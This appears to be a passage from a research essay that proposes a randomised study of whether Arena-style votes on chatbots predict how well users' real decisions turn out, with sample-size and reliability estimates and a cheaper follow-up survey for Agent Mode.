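The first three studies establish that approval does not always match benefit, but they do not use models' Arena ranks. Bean and colleagues used models that had Arena ranks, but too few to calculate a correlation. The Alignment Index covers enough models for Arena to publish a correlation with its text scores, but that correlation would concern the agents' conduct rather than later effects on people.

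A better study could combine a battle with a randomised trial. Each participant would bring a real decision, such as how to prepare for an interview or which of two repairs to pay for, discuss it with two anonymous models drawn from a list of 20, and vote as on Arena. The researchers would then randomly assign the participant one of the two models to continue with alone. After a month, they would check how the decision had turned out, using records or independent assessors where possible because people may defend a choice they have already made. A control group would make its decisions without a chatbot.

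The researchers randomly assign whether people continue with the model they voted for, so they can compare those who do with those who do not. If the first group does better, the votes contained information about usefulness, or people made more effort to follow a model they liked. Recording how closely each person followed the advice would help distinguish these explanations. The researchers can also use the same data to rank the 20 models by their users' outcomes and compare that ranking with Arena's.

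With 6,000 participants, 300 would continue with each model. Suppose that about 60% of decisions turn out well and that the models' true success rates have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Chance would add an error of about 2.8 points to each measured rate, so the outcome ranking would have a reliability of about 0.76. Even a perfect Arena ranking would then have an expected correlation with it of at most 0.87. Among the leading models, the true rates might have a standard deviation of only 1 point, which would reduce reliability to 0.11 and the maximum expected correlation to about 0.33. Raising reliability to 0.5 would then take about 2,400 people per model.

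Ethics would limit which decisions the study could include. Researchers could not let a participant follow advice to combine two dangerous drugs, so medical questions would need a clinician who could step in, and the study would then miss some of the worst outcomes. A month is also long enough that several of the 20 models might have successors before the results appeared.

Starting with Agent Mode would be cheaper, because Arena already assigns its models at random there. Arena could contact a sample of users a week after the session and ask whether the program still ran, whether they had found errors in the spreadsheet and whether any files were missing. Users with bad results might be more likely to reply, but Arena could limit this bias by paying a small random sample enough that nearly all of them answer.
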